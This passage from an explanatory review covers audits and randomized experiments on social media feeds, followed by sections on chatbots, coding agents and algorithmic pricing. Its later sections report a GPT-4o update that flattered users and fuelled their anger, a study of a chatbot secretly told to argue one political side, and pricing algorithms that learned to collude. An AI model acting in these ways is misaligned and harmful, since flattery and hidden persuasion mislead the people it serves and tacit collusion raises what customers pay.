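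*Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections* (Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues, 2026) reports 323 completed week-long runs with puppets, accounts controlled by the researchers, on real phones. Each partisan puppet watched up to 400 videos from one side and then spent six days on the "For You" page. Republican puppets received about 11.5% more content that agreed with their side than Democratic puppets did. Attacks on the puppet's own party made up 14.2% of the partisan videos shown to Democratic puppets and 5.8% of those shown to Republican ones.

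The team found that likes, comments, views and follower counts could not explain the difference. They still don't attribute the difference to TikTok's ranking rules, because it might come from the supply of videos or from engagement data that only TikTok holds. TikTok may also have responded partly to the type of creator, since eight of the twelve Democratic sources of training videos were office-holders, while the Republican sources were more often independent creators. *Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok* (2026) recommends that outside auditors without a platform's cooperation draw only "bounded, correlational conclusions", which suits this result.

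### How findings expire

An audit describes a feed at one time, and repeating it later can be surprisingly hard. Mosnar, Skurla and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, set out to redo earlier sock-puppet audits, mainly one by Boeker and Urman from 2022 and one by Vombatkere and colleagues from 2024. The work took about nine person-months. When they ran their own puppets in early 2025, more than three years after the older audit, much had changed:

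| | Earlier audits | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity between the feeds of two identical accounts | About 35% | About 10% |
| Action with the strongest effect on the feed | Following a creator | Watching a video |
| Effect of watching for longer | Little beyond 75% of the video | Strong at four times its length |
| Share of videos matching the puppet's interests | 30–50% | About 36% |

Some of the causes lay in the methods. The published code of one earlier audit was incomplete, and the code of the other was no longer online. In some earlier tests, puppets had watched the videos they were supposed to like for less time than the rest, which could explain why watching had seemed to matter so little. The choice of measure also made a large difference. Mosnar and colleagues measured a huge effect of an account's country on its feed when they compared hashtags strictly, but a much smaller effect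 when they compared them more loosely.

The content had changed too. Boeker and Urman's puppets had looked for videos about a sports event held that year, and TikTok was unlikely to recommend those videos three years later. By 2025, about 25% of items were advertisements and 5% were livestreams. TikTok had also become stricter about bots, and it banned 20 of the team's accounts during or after the audit.

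Mosnar and colleagues suspect that TikTok now tries out more topics on new users, which would explain why identical accounts see such different videos. They could not confirm this because the earlier teams had not published the videos their test accounts saw, and without those nobody can tell whether the algorithm changed or the content did. The finding that watching a video now influences recommendations most is also uncertain, because the recommender may never have received most of the test accounts' likes and follows. These were missing from the data the team requested from TikTok, apparently because the accounts had used the website instead of the app.

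The European Union's Digital Services Act calls for regular audits of large platforms, but a regulator who orders a change can't verify it if nobody can repeat the audit. Some disputes about YouTube's older recommendations may be impossible to settle, because YouTube changed the system substantially in 2019. Hosseinmardi and colleagues note that testing claims about the earlier system would require rebuilding it.

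### AI agents as simulated users

Simple scripts make unconvincing people, so some auditors now let language models decide what a puppet does. In November 2024 Morosini and colleagues ran 1,120 accounts on X, each controlled by OpenAI's GPT-4o model. They wrote 14 personas based on American census data and a survey of political types, and gave each persona 80 accounts. For every post, GPT-4o read the text and chose whether to like it, follow its author, read the replies or ignore it. The accounts visited both the algorithmic "For You" feed and the chronological "Following" feed. The table shows how much more or less common each type of post was in the algorithmic feed:

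| Type of post | All personas | Left-leaning personas | Right-leaning personas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right-leaning | +23% | +22% | +25% |
| Left-leaning | −6% (not significant) | −1% (not significant) | −17% |
| Toxic | +39% | +80% | −4% (not significant) |

These results seem to contradict those of Ye and colleagues, who studied the same platform in some of the same weeks and found that left-leaning accounts saw less of prominent right-wing voices. Here too, the result depends heavily on what the feed is compared with. Suppose that right-leaning posts make up 10% of a left-leaning account's chronological feed, 12% of its algorithmic feed and 20% of a balanced account's algorithmic feed. The algorithm has then increased the left-leaning account's share of right-leaning posts by 20% relative to its chronological feed, but that share is still 40% lower than the balanced account's.

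Morosini and colleagues also changed the age, gender or location that some accounts presented to X, while GPT-4o kept acting out the same persona. These changes had no clear average effect. But 26 of the 252 effects estimated for individual personas were statistically significant, about twice as many as chance would produce. These effects went in different directions, so an audit of averages alone would have missed them.

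Morosini and colleagues argue that GPT-4o doesn't have to react to posts as a person would, as long as it behaves consistently and realistically enough for X to personalise the feed. If GPT-4o likes too many angry posts, it does so whether the account's stated age is 25 or 55, so the error cancels when they compare the two. This works if the error adds the same amount to both sides, but not if the unusual likes change how X responds to age. The argument is weaker still for the figures in the table, as the team acknowledges, because whatever GPT-4o likes affects what X shows next. The instructions also pushed GPT-4o to react to at least one post in five.

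Audits that use simulated people may not show what real people would see, because simulated people can behave differently. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) compared simulated and real users in tests of AI agents that carry out tasks for people. On tasks where the agents never succeeded with simulated users, they succeeded 31% of the time with real Americans. On tasks where they succeeded 60% of the time with simulated users, they succeeded 39% of the time with real ones. *Do Recommendation Algorithms Work When Users Are LLM Agents?* (2026) studied Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and found that popularity and network structure shaped the agents' behaviour more than individual taste did. If the agents used in audits behave the same way, a recommendation algorithm will have less individual taste to respond to than it does with people, and the audit may understate personalisation. Neither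 study tested agents on X, so the size of the problem there is unknown.

### What the accounts cannot record

Even a complete record of what people saw would not show how it affected them. A Democrat who keeps seeing videos that attack Democrats might be persuaded, become angry or scroll past, and an audit using sock puppets cannot show which, because these accounts have no opinions to change. Ibrahim and colleagues also surveyed 1,008 TikTok users, and Republicans were more likely than Democrats to say that their feeds had shifted towards their own party. This suggests that people notice the skew, but the researchers state that their work does not assess whether exposure changes attitudes. Finding that out requires altering what real people see and then questioning them. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* describes research that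 did this with YouTube videos.

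## What happened to people's views when feeds were changed in experiments?

In experiments that change people's feeds, researchers must assign the altered feed at random, because people who choose a feed may already think differently from those who don't. The 2023 experiment on X is especially useful because it tested the effects of turning the algorithm on and turning it off separately.

### Turning X's algorithm on and off

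Gauthier and colleagues ran their experiment without X's cooperation, a few months after Twitter published its code. They relied on every user's ability to choose between the algorithmic "For You" feed and the "Following" feed, which showed posts from followed accounts, newest first. The polling company YouGov recruited Americans who used X at least several times a month. At the start, 76% had the algorithmic feed, X's default, and 24% had the chronological one. The researchers then randomly assigned each person to one of the two feeds and paid participants to stay on it for about seven weeks. Afterwards, about 85% said they had done so always or most of the time.

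Among people who began on the chronological feed, 580 had to switch to the algorithm and 626 stayed where they were. Among people who began on the algorithmic feed, 1,841 had to switch it off and 1,918 kept it. The groups gave these answers at the end:

| | Began chronological, stayed | Began chronological, switched algorithm on | Began algorithmic, stayed | Began algorithmic, switched algorithm off |
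|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prioritise issues important to Republicans, such as immigration and crime | 37.8% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 44.3% |
| Consider the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Hold a negative view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |

Turning the algorithm on moved all three answers in a conservative direction, by 4.7, 5.5 and 7.4 percentage points before rounding. An index combining all the questions about policy and current events rose by 0.12 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21). A standard deviation measures how widely answers spread around the average, and a shift of 0.12 would move someone from the middle of the group to about the 55th percentile.

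Turning the algorithm off changed the index by 0.02 standard deviations, which is indistinguishable from zero. This comparison included three times as many people, so a small sample does not explain the missing effect.

Neither switch changed which party people identified with or their affective polarization, the gap between how warmly they feel towards their own party and towards the other one. *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* (2026), a summary from Hodler's university, the University of St. Gallen, suggests that opinions on current issues shift faster than political identities, which may take much longer than a few weeks to change.

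X's ranking formula has no political term, so nobody could have predicted from the code alone which way opinions would move. Someone with the live model and all the posts could have made a better prediction. The researchers recorded the first 100 posts that several hundred participants would see in each feed. In the algorithmic feed, conservative posts were about 20% more common, liberal posts 3% more common, posts from political activists 27% more common, and posts from news organisations 58% less common. Someone who had calculated these figures might well have guessed that users' views would move to the right.

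The same reasoning would have misled the observer about who would change their mind. The algorithm raised the conservative share of political posts more in Democrats' feeds (from 5.4% to 9.3%) than in those of Republicans and independents (from 52.4% to 54.2%), yet the change in views seems to have been mainly among Republicans and independents. Gauthier and colleagues warn that their sample is too small to test such differences reliably.

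Even the direction of the effect may differ elsewhere. Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), argues that the algorithm promotes whatever engages people, and that in this setting the most engaging political posts happened to be more conservative. If he is right, the same algorithm could favour the left in a country with different media and users.

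### Why turning it off changed so little

The researchers' university reports that the difference between the effects of switching the algorithm on and switching it off was "very surprising at first". The researchers attribute it to people continuing to follow accounts that the algorithm introduced to them. The "For You" feed shows posts from strangers, and some people follow those strangers. If they later choose the chronological feed, they still see posts from those accounts, because that feed shows posts from the accounts they follow.

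Among the 2,387 participants whose followed accounts the team could see, those who had switched the algorithm on were more likely to follow conservative activists, by 0.18 standard deviations. They were no more likely to follow liberal accounts or news outlets. The team also examined participants' chronological feeds at the end of the experiment, whichever feed they had been using. For people who had switched the algorithm on, these feeds had 60% more posts by conservative accounts, an increase of 9 percentage points. There had been no such difference before the experiment. People who turned the algorithm off didn't significantly change the kinds of accounts they followed.

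Gauthier and colleagues point out that experiments in which people left Facebook altogether fit the same explanation. Leaving cuts people off from both the algorithm and the accounts they follow, and in a 2018 experiment it reduced political polarization. In a similar experiment in 2020, leaving lowered participants' reported net votes for Trump, but the effect missed the significance threshold the researchers had set in advance.

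The main reason for doubt is that people had chosen their own starting feed. Users of the chronological feed were older and better educated, and more of them used X to follow the news. Weighting the two groups to match on such characteristics made little difference to the results. But an unmeasured trait, such as a desire for control, could lead someone both to choose the chronological feed and to react strongly to losing it. In that case, the algorithm might have had little effect on the typical user, so turning it off would have reversed little.

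The table provides weak evidence against this. People who had just switched the algorithm on ended up with much the same opinions as people who had used it all along, as one would expect if the algorithm had changed the second group's opinions years earlier. But the resemblance could be a coincidence, since people were not randomly assigned to use the algorithm before 2023. A direct test would turn the algorithm on for users of the chronological feed and later turn it off for a random half of them, but nobody in this experiment went through both steps. The paper describes the new follows as "helping explain" the difference, which fits the evidence better than the university's statement that they explain it.

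Anyone who knew that one feed introduces strangers and the other shows followed accounts could have predicted that the first would affect the second. But no one can tell from the feeds' rules how many people will follow an activist, how few will later unfollow, or what years of seeing activists' posts will do to their opinions.

### Facebook and Instagram in 2020

*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment that academics ran with Meta's cooperation during the 2020 American election. They moved a random sample of consenting Facebook and Instagram users from the default algorithm to a chronological feed. These users spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, and on Facebook they saw less uncivil language. After three months, their political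 knowledge, polarization and other main attitudes had not changed significantly.

The experiment only tested turning the algorithm off, though many readers took its result as evidence that feed algorithms have little political influence. The result agrees with the half of the X experiment that also turned the algorithm off. Neither finding shows how an algorithm affected people when they first encountered it.

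The Meta experiments also could not rule out small effects that build up. According to the Integrity Institute's *How Much Has Social Media Affected Polarization?*, the estimated effect of about six weeks of altered ranking on affective polarization was less than 0.03 standard deviations, while polarization in the United States has grown by 1.1. If an effect of 0.03 were added every six weeks, the total would reach 1.1 in less than five years. But effects could just as well fade, and the institute's researcher sees other reasons to doubt that social media contributed much. Tech Policy Press' *What can we learn from the first studies* gives the simpler explanation that most people have stable attitudes about things that matter to them, and that briefly changing one source of information while the others stay the same often has no measurable effect.

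Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) then disputed what the experiment had compared. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, they pointed out that Meta had made 63 emergency changes to Facebook's feed during the study, which the original paper did not report. These "break-glass" measures aimed to make news from untrustworthy sources less visible after the election. They changed the ordinary algorithmic feed, which was the experiment's baseline.

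Using a separate dataset from Meta, Bagchi and colleagues found that untrustworthy sources' share of news views fell by about 24% from election day on 3 November until early March 2021. Guess and colleagues had reported that the algorithmic feed contained 40.9% less untrustworthy content than the chronological one. If the measures cut such content by 24% for the last 51 of the experiment's 91 days and did not affect the chronological feed, the gap without them would have been about 32%. This figure is only illustrative, because the two teams defined untrustworthy content differently and a surge of election rumours may have hidden part of the measures' effect.

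The original researchers replied that their results referred to the algorithm Facebook used at the time, and that their paper had warned that a different algorithm might give different results. Courthouse News' *Researchers question claim about Facebook news algorithm curbing election misinformation* reports that they stood by their conclusions. Meta had funded the study and supplied 12 of its authors, but had no right to approve the paper before publication. The company told the editor of *Science* that it had been open about the measures. Michael Wagner, the project's independent observer, said that Facebook had announced them publicly but the researchers had not discussed them much.

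The objection is strongest against the claim that Facebook's normal algorithm protects people from misinformation. Its implications for the finding about attitudes are less clear. The measures probably widened the difference between what the two groups saw, yet the groups' attitudes still did not diverge. But if the usual algorithm does polarize people, the measures could have hidden this effect by making the feed temporarily calmer.

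If Facebook had kept a public record of changes to its algorithm, the researchers would have known which version their comparison group was using. A copy of the code from September 2020 would have been out of date by November. Bagchi and colleagues note that platforms do not register changes to their algorithms the way scientists register experiments in advance, and that the public still does not know when most of the 63 changes took effect or exactly what they did. A record of changes would make experiments easier to interpret, but researchers would still have to run them.

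### Moving hostile posts up or down

Replacing a whole feed changes many things at once, and their effects may cancel out. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues therefore changed only one kind of post in their study, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024; final version published in *Science* in 2025).

The researchers' browser extension intercepted participants' "For You" feeds on X, and a language model checked the political posts for eight attitudes, such as support for undemocratic practices, dislike of the other party and opposition to bipartisanship. They treated a post as hostile if it expressed at least four of these attitudes. Such posts made up about a tenth of what participants normally saw.

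In the summer of 2024, 1,256 American users took part for ten days. Their feeds stayed the same for the first three days. For the next seven, the extension moved hostile posts far down the feed for one group, and gave another group extra hostile posts that matched their own politics. Each of these groups had a control group whose feeds did not change.

| Compared with the control group | Hostile posts pushed down | Hostile posts added |
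|---|---|---|
| Exposure to hostile posts | −91% | +23% |
| Warmth towards the other party afterwards, from 0 to 100 | +2.1 | −2.5 |
| Anger while using the feed, from 0 to 100 | −5.1 | +5.1 |
| Sadness while using the feed, from 0 to 100 | −3.7 | +4.4 |

The researchers had predicted the direction of the effect from earlier research on political hostility and a laboratory test with a fixed feed. They did not need X's ranking code, because the extension worked on whatever posts X delivered.

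The size of the effect would have been harder to predict. The reduction in exposure was about four times as large as the increase, but the two changes in warmth were nearly equal in size. The estimates are imprecise, with confidence intervals from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees for reduced exposure and from −4.79 to −0.17 for increased exposure. The added posts also came from other participants' feeds, so they may have differed from the ones the extension pushed down. Even so, these results don't support the assumption that feelings change in proportion to exposure.

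Piccardi and colleagues compare the change in warmth to about three years of growing hostility between American parties. This comparison describes only the size of the change. They asked about warmth only up to the day after the experiment, so we can't tell how long the change lasted. The differences in anger and sadness did not show up in the final survey, so they were probably brief.

The experiment found no significant changes in likes, reposts or time spent on X. A company that judged a new ranking rule by its usual engagement figures could therefore change how users feel about their political opponents without noticing. X could have a record of every parameter and click and still lack the data to detect this effect.

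Differences between the two studies may explain why these results differ from those of the 2023 X experiment, in which affective polarization did not change. Turning off an algorithm does not remove hostile posts from the accounts people already follow, while the extension pushed down nearly all of them. The studies also took place a year apart, the second during a presidential campaign.

### Ranking by clicks and ranking by stated preference

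If hostile posts make people colder towards the other party, it matters whether engagement ranking favours such posts. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*. In February 2023, shortly before Twitter released its code, they collected the first ten tweets the algorithm had selected for each of 806 American users, along with the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. They mixed the tweets together and asked the user about each one.

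The tweets the algorithm selected were more partisan than those in the chronological feed and more hostile to the other side, both by 0.24 standard deviations. Its political tweets were also much angrier, by 0.75 standard deviations. After reading one of these political tweets, users felt worse about the other side (by 0.17) and slightly better about their own (by 0.08). Users slightly preferred the algorithm's selection overall, but they said they wanted to see its political tweets less than those in the chronological feed (by 0.18).

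Milli and colleagues wrote down five predictions in advance. Four were right, including those about partisanship, hostility and feelings towards the other side. They based these predictions on Twitter's ranking of posts by engagement and on research into what attracts people's attention. This is good evidence that someone who knows a system's objective and something about people can foresee the direction of some effects without having the code.

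The researchers' fifth prediction was that the algorithm's tweets would leave readers happier and less angry, sad or anxious, because companies test their algorithms to see which versions bring users back. Readers did feel happier, but also angrier, sadder and more anxious. The researchers started from a reasonable belief about what the company was optimising and still got three of the four emotions wrong.

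The researchers also tested a feed made up of the ten tweets each user most wanted to see, out of roughly twenty collected for that user. This feed was less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's selection, as a designer might hope. But almost all of the reduction in partisanship came from removing tweets by the user's political opponents. The feed therefore showed less hostility towards the user's own side, but about as much towards the other side. The result might differ if X chose from all its posts, which may include more from civil opponents.

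Participants reported these reactions to single tweets immediately after reading them, and the reactions may not last. The results could also understate the effect of engagement ranking. Milli and colleagues point out that if users have learned to write angrier posts because the algorithm ranks them higher, those posts appear in the chronological feed too. Comparing the two feeds would then miss that part of the effect.

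Every experiment described here changed the feeds of a few hundred or a few thousand people while everyone else carried on as before, so none of them shows what would happen if everyone's feed changed. If X turned off its algorithm for all users, activists would have less reason to write posts that suit the algorithm, and the chronological feed would fill with different posts. In *Reranking Social Media Feeds*, a guide to their browser method, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) write that the method cannot measure such effects, because that requires changing the experience of entire groups of connected users together.

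### When the past still counts

In the basic theory of performative prediction, the data distribution $D(\theta)$ depends only on the model currently deployed, so an algorithm's effects cannot outlast it. The X experiment contradicts this. It randomly assigned some users of the chronological feed to spend seven weeks with the algorithmic feed, while others stayed on the chronological one. At the end, the same chronological rule would have shown the two groups noticeably different posts.

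Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2020), in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, extended the theory to allow for history. They replace the distribution map with a transition map, which takes the population's previous state as well as the new model:

$$d_t=\mathrm{Tr}(d_{t-1};\theta_t)$$

Here $d_{t-1}$ is the distribution of people's data before the company deploys the model $\theta_t$, and $d_t$ is the distribution afterwards. Even someone who knows $\theta_t$ completely and also knows the transition map cannot calculate $d_t$ without knowing $d_{t-1}$.

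The past does not always matter forever. Brown and colleagues limit how strongly the next state can depend on the previous state and on the model:

$$W_1\big(\mathrm{Tr}(d;\theta),\mathrm{Tr}(d';\theta')\big)\le\varepsilon\,W_1(d,d')+\varepsilon\,\lVert\theta-\theta'\rVert$$

Suppose two populations start out different and then live under the same model. The last term is zero, so after each round the distance between them is at most $\varepsilon$ times what it was before. If $\varepsilon$ is below 1, both populations approach the same state, which depends only on the model. An observer could then ignore the populations' histories if the company kept the model in place for long enough.

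Followed accounts may not meet this condition. The share of posts by conservative accounts in chronological feeds was 9 percentage points, or 60%, higher in the exposed group, which implies shares of about 15% in the unexposed group and 24% in the exposed group. If nobody ever unfollows an account and nothing else changes, both shares stay the same. The gap never shrinks, so no $\varepsilon$ below 1 satisfies the condition. Any starting share then persists under the chronological rule, so the rule alone does not determine what people will see.

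Suppose instead that 2% of the gap disappears each week as people unfollow accounts. Half of it would be gone after about 34 weeks, and eventually earlier use of the algorithm would no longer matter. The X experiment can't distinguish these two cases, because seven weeks at that rate would remove only about 13% of the gap. If opinions faded at the same pace, an effect of 0.12 standard deviations would shrink by only 0.016, while the margin of error for people who switched the algorithm off was roughly 0.04. The experiment therefore shows that the algorithm's influence may outlast its use by weeks, but not whether it lasts for a year or permanently.

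A slow response would not by itself explain why only one switch had an effect. In one of Brown and colleagues' examples, the population moves a fixed fraction $\delta$ of the way towards its new resting state in each round:

$$\mathrm{Tr}(d;\theta)=(1-\delta)\,d+\delta\,D(\theta)$$

If X's users behaved like this, and the two starting groups were alike and had already settled, turning the algorithm off for seven weeks would have moved opinions as far to the left as turning it on moved them to the right. It did not, so either the groups were different kinds of people or responses depend on the direction of the change, for example because following an account is easier than unfollowing it. Both explanations are about users, so reading the two ranking rules would not help anyone choose between them.

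Retraining is also less stable when outcomes depend on the past. In the school district example, retraining settles if the dropout rate's sensitivity to the forecast is below 1. Suppose the rate also depends on the previous year's rate, because discouraged pupils influence younger ones. If each influence has a strength of 0.6, their combined strength is 1.2, and the gap between the forecast and its stable value grows by a fifth every year. Brown and colleagues use a similar example to show that this dependence on the past can stop retraining from converging.

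The condition for forgetting the past also assumes that the company doesn't change its model. Kehrenberg and colleagues note that Brown and colleagues define the best strategy as deploying a single model and judging it by its long-term loss. X changes its feed too often for that assumption to hold. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) allows the data to depend on every model deployed so far, and gives music platforms as an example. It looks for stable sequences of models, meaning that no single fixed model would have had a lower loss on the data the sequence produced.

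However, an observer may not need the whole history. In Brown and colleagues' version, the population's present state contains everything relevant about the past, so an observer who knew whom X's users follow and what they now believe could start from that, without knowing which algorithms X used before.

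## Do the same limits hold for chatbots and AI agents?

A feed arranges what other people have written, so its effects depend on their posts as well as on its ranking rule. A chatbot writes its own replies, which gives its developer more control over what users see, so understanding the model might help someone foresee more of its effects. The same may be true of AI agents, language models that carry out tasks with software tools. When agents deal mostly with one another, much of what responds to them is also software, which researchers can inspect and copy.

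### The update that OpenAI withdrew

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By 27 April the company had seen that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the older version the next day.

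OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that during training, the model writes responses, several reward signals score them, and the training software adjusts the model towards responses that score well. The weight of each signal shapes the result, much as engagement weights shape a feed. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. A flattering answer that users rated highly could then outscore a frank one that the main signal favoured.

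OpenAI had tested the update before releasing it. Automated tests on prepared questions generally looked good, and the few users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the company gave more weight to the users' reactions. None of the tests it required before launch measured sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk for some time.

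The missing knowledge here was mostly about the model. GPT-4o had the flaw before the public used it, and checking its internals for such traits might have revealed the problem. This supports interpretability only modestly, because an ordinary test with the right questions could probably have found the flaw too. OpenAI later said it would add such tests to its launch process.

The trial with users failed for a different reason. It mainly recorded what people liked and how they used the model, and someone who is told that their bad plan is brilliant may well press thumbs up. A larger trial with the same measurements would have produced a more precise result, but it would still have been wrong. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT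 change over time.

How much harm a sycophantic model does also depends on what people ask it. Flattery is less likely to hurt someone formatting a spreadsheet than someone deciding whether to leave a marriage. OpenAI wrote that people had begun to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which had been less common even a year earlier. An engineer who found the flaw inside the model would have known what to fix, but not how many people were relying on the model for such decisions.

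### Persuasion without an audience

*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven language models in survey experiments with 19,145 people and found that the models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. A company might therefore be able to shift public opinion by quietly instructing its chatbot to take a side.

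Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested this inference in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a chatbot service with features like ChatGPT's and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota, who spent four weeks getting used to it. They then randomly assigned 3,160 of these voters to three groups for eight weeks. In one group, the chatbot was secretly instructed to argue against the user's opinion on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, but only in passing and when it fit naturally into the conversation. The other two groups used the ordinary chatbot. At the end, one of these two groups also had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

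| | Eight weeks of covert argument | One openly persuasive conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in an index of three questions | 0.034 standard deviations | 0.36 standard deviations |
| Shift in support for a payment of $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |
| Typical length of the passages on basic income | 54 words per conversation | 212 words |
| Increase in users' sense that the chatbot was trying to persuade them | 0.13 standard deviations | 1.55 standard deviations |

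The 1-point shift is statistically indistinguishable from zero (confidence interval −1.6 to 3.7). The more sensitive index did detect an effect, but only barely.

Both models that the service used could persuade people. In a separate test, one conversation about basic income moved opinions by 0.56 standard deviations with DeepSeek V3.2 and by 0.82 with Claude Sonnet 5. But the covert chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people in its group never encountered the subject. Velez and colleagues had chosen basic income partly because it comes up naturally in talk about jobs and money. Abortion would have given the chatbot even fewer opportunities, since only 0.04% of conversations concerned it.

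Rarity explains only part of the difference. People assigned to the covert group were 51 percentage points more likely to encounter the intended argument. If the argument had worked as well on them as the open conversation did, the average shift would have been about 0.51 × 0.36, or 0.18 standard deviations, five times the actual figure. A passing remark is presumably less convincing than a sustained argument. Its effect may also have faded, since some of the covert remarks were weeks old when the team measured their effect, whereas it measured the open conversation's effect immediately. Among people who had an opening for the topic within the previous day, the estimated effect on those who received the argument was 0.14, but Velez and colleagues warn against treating this comparison as causal.

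The researchers wrote the secret instructions themselves and tested them on participants' real conversations from the first four weeks. They expected nearly everyone in the covert group to encounter the argument, but after five weeks only a third had. They then added suggested topics and an economic news story to the service for all three groups, which raised the share to 60%.

Running the model on records of earlier conversations helped predict how often users would have persuasive conversations, but not how much those conversations would persuade them. The third of users with the most predicted openings had 2.4 times as many persuasive conversations as the third with the fewest, but were no more persuaded.

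A determined company might have a larger effect than this experiment found, for instance by training a model to persuade or by slanting its answers on many subjects. But pushing harder also puts users off. Even with the restrained instructions, users found the chatbot more biased and were less willing to keep using it. Persuasion was also probably easier in the experiment than it would normally be, because Velez and colleagues paid people to have at least ten conversations a week and chose an issue on which few Americans have firm opinions.

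### More code, but not many more releases

Programmers save their work in small bundles called commits. They submit groups of commits for colleagues to review, called pull requests, and then publish a finished version, called a release. An AI tool can speed up writing code without speeding up review or release.

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. Some used autocomplete, which suggests code as they type. Others used interactive agents, which edit files while the developer watches, or autonomous agents, which complete a task alone. Together, the three tools increased commits by 180%, projects by 50% and releases by 30%.

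Comparing the 180% increase in commits with the 30% increase in releases slightly exaggerates the gap, because autonomous agents cannot publish releases. But interactive agents alone show the same pattern, with 109% more commits and 20% more releases.

The developers had chosen whether to use AI, and people may adopt a new tool just when they are starting to work harder. Demirer and colleagues compared each adopter with a similar developer from a year earlier and examined two tools without AI. A paid GitHub subscription had no lasting effect on commits, but commits rose by about 23% after developers adopted Docker, which packages software. The timing of adoption could therefore account for some of the rise in commits after developers adopted AI, but probably not most of it.

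To explain why the gains shrink, the team modelled software production as a series of stages, each combining material from the stage before with human effort such as reviewing. If the material grows by a factor $A$ and human effort stays the same, the stage's output grows by a factor of

$$G(A)=\left[\theta A^{\rho}+(1-\theta)\right]^{1/\rho},\qquad \rho=\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}$$

Here $\theta$ measures how strongly the stage depends on the incoming material. The elasticity of substitution $\sigma$ measures how easily more material can make up for a shortage of human effort. The results for autocomplete fit best with $\theta=0.75$ and $\sigma=0.25$, which makes $\rho=-3$. Doubling the code then raises the next stage's output by only 43%. Applying the formula again at each stage gives these increases:

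| | Autocomplete, measured | Autocomplete, formula | Unlimited code, formula | Interactive agents, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 228% | 228% (starting point) | Unlimited | 741% |
| Files | 51% | 54% | 59% | 187% |
| Commits | 36% | 30% | 32% | 109% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 19% | 20% | 65% |
| Projects | 14% | 13% | 14% | 26% |
| Releases | 10% | 9% | 9% | 20% |

In this model, even an unlimited supply of free code would raise releases by only 9%, about as much as autocomplete already does. The formula fits the autocomplete results well partly because the team chose its two numbers to match them. Interactive agents exceed the model's limit because they also help with later stages, for example by summarising changes for a reviewer. As agents take over more of the process, the gap between code and releases may narrow.

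Users also have to find a new release. The number of new iPhone and iPad apps rose from 30,000–50,000 a month to about 100,000 by April 2026, but the total number of ratings that each month's new apps received in their first three months stayed roughly flat. The share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings rose from 79% to 86%. Demirer and colleagues cannot tell whether the additional apps were poor or people had no time to discover them.

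Knowing more about the models would improve forecasts of how much code developers write. The effect of the coding agent Claude Code on commits, for instance, rose sharply after Anthropic released a stronger model. Forecasting how much software developers release also requires knowledge of the organisations that use the tools. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026) reports that about two-fifths of the variation in how long agents' pull requests take to resolve comes from differences between repositories, the projects in which developers keep their code.

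Companies can also reorganise in response to the tools. In *AI boosts worker productivity*, Eastwood reports that Demirer suggests smaller teams and more resources for the later stages of development. If managers follow this advice, human effort, which the formula holds fixed, will change, and so will the same model's effect on releases.

### Prices that no seller planned

Models that learn from one another's effects can behave chaotically, but they can also settle into a stable pattern that harms people. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) simulated a market in which simple algorithms set prices. The algorithms used Q-learning, which keeps a table of the profit expected from each price in each situation and updates it with experience. They consistently learned, without communicating, to charge more than the competitive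 price. If one undercut the others, prices stayed low for a period and then gradually rose again.

A Q-learning table is much easier to read than a neural network. Yet a regulator who read the table of a single seller could not work out what customers would pay, because this depends on the other sellers too. Suppose that two sellers each earn 5 a week at a high price. One of them can earn 8 for a week by undercutting the other, but this starts a permanent price war in which both earn 3. If a seller values next week's profit at $\delta$ times this week's, keeping the price high is worthwhile when

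$$\frac{5}{1-\delta}\ge 8+\frac{3\delta}{1-\delta}$$

which means that $\delta$ must be at least 0.6. Two sellers with a $\delta$ of 0.7 can keep prices high. If one of them faces a rival with a $\delta$ of 0.5, the rival will undercut it and prices will fall, even though the first seller's software is exactly the same. The theoretical model in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) likewise predicts that differences in patience make high prices harder to sustain.

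German petrol stations provide evidence from a real market. In a 2020 working paper, Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu looked at places where two stations compete. Profit margins did not change when one station adopted pricing software, but rose by 28% when both did. A later version of the study, quoted by Harrington (2024), found that among three competitors, margins rose only if all three adopted the software. The researchers had to infer adoption dates from sudden changes in the stations' pricing, so some of the dates may be wrong.

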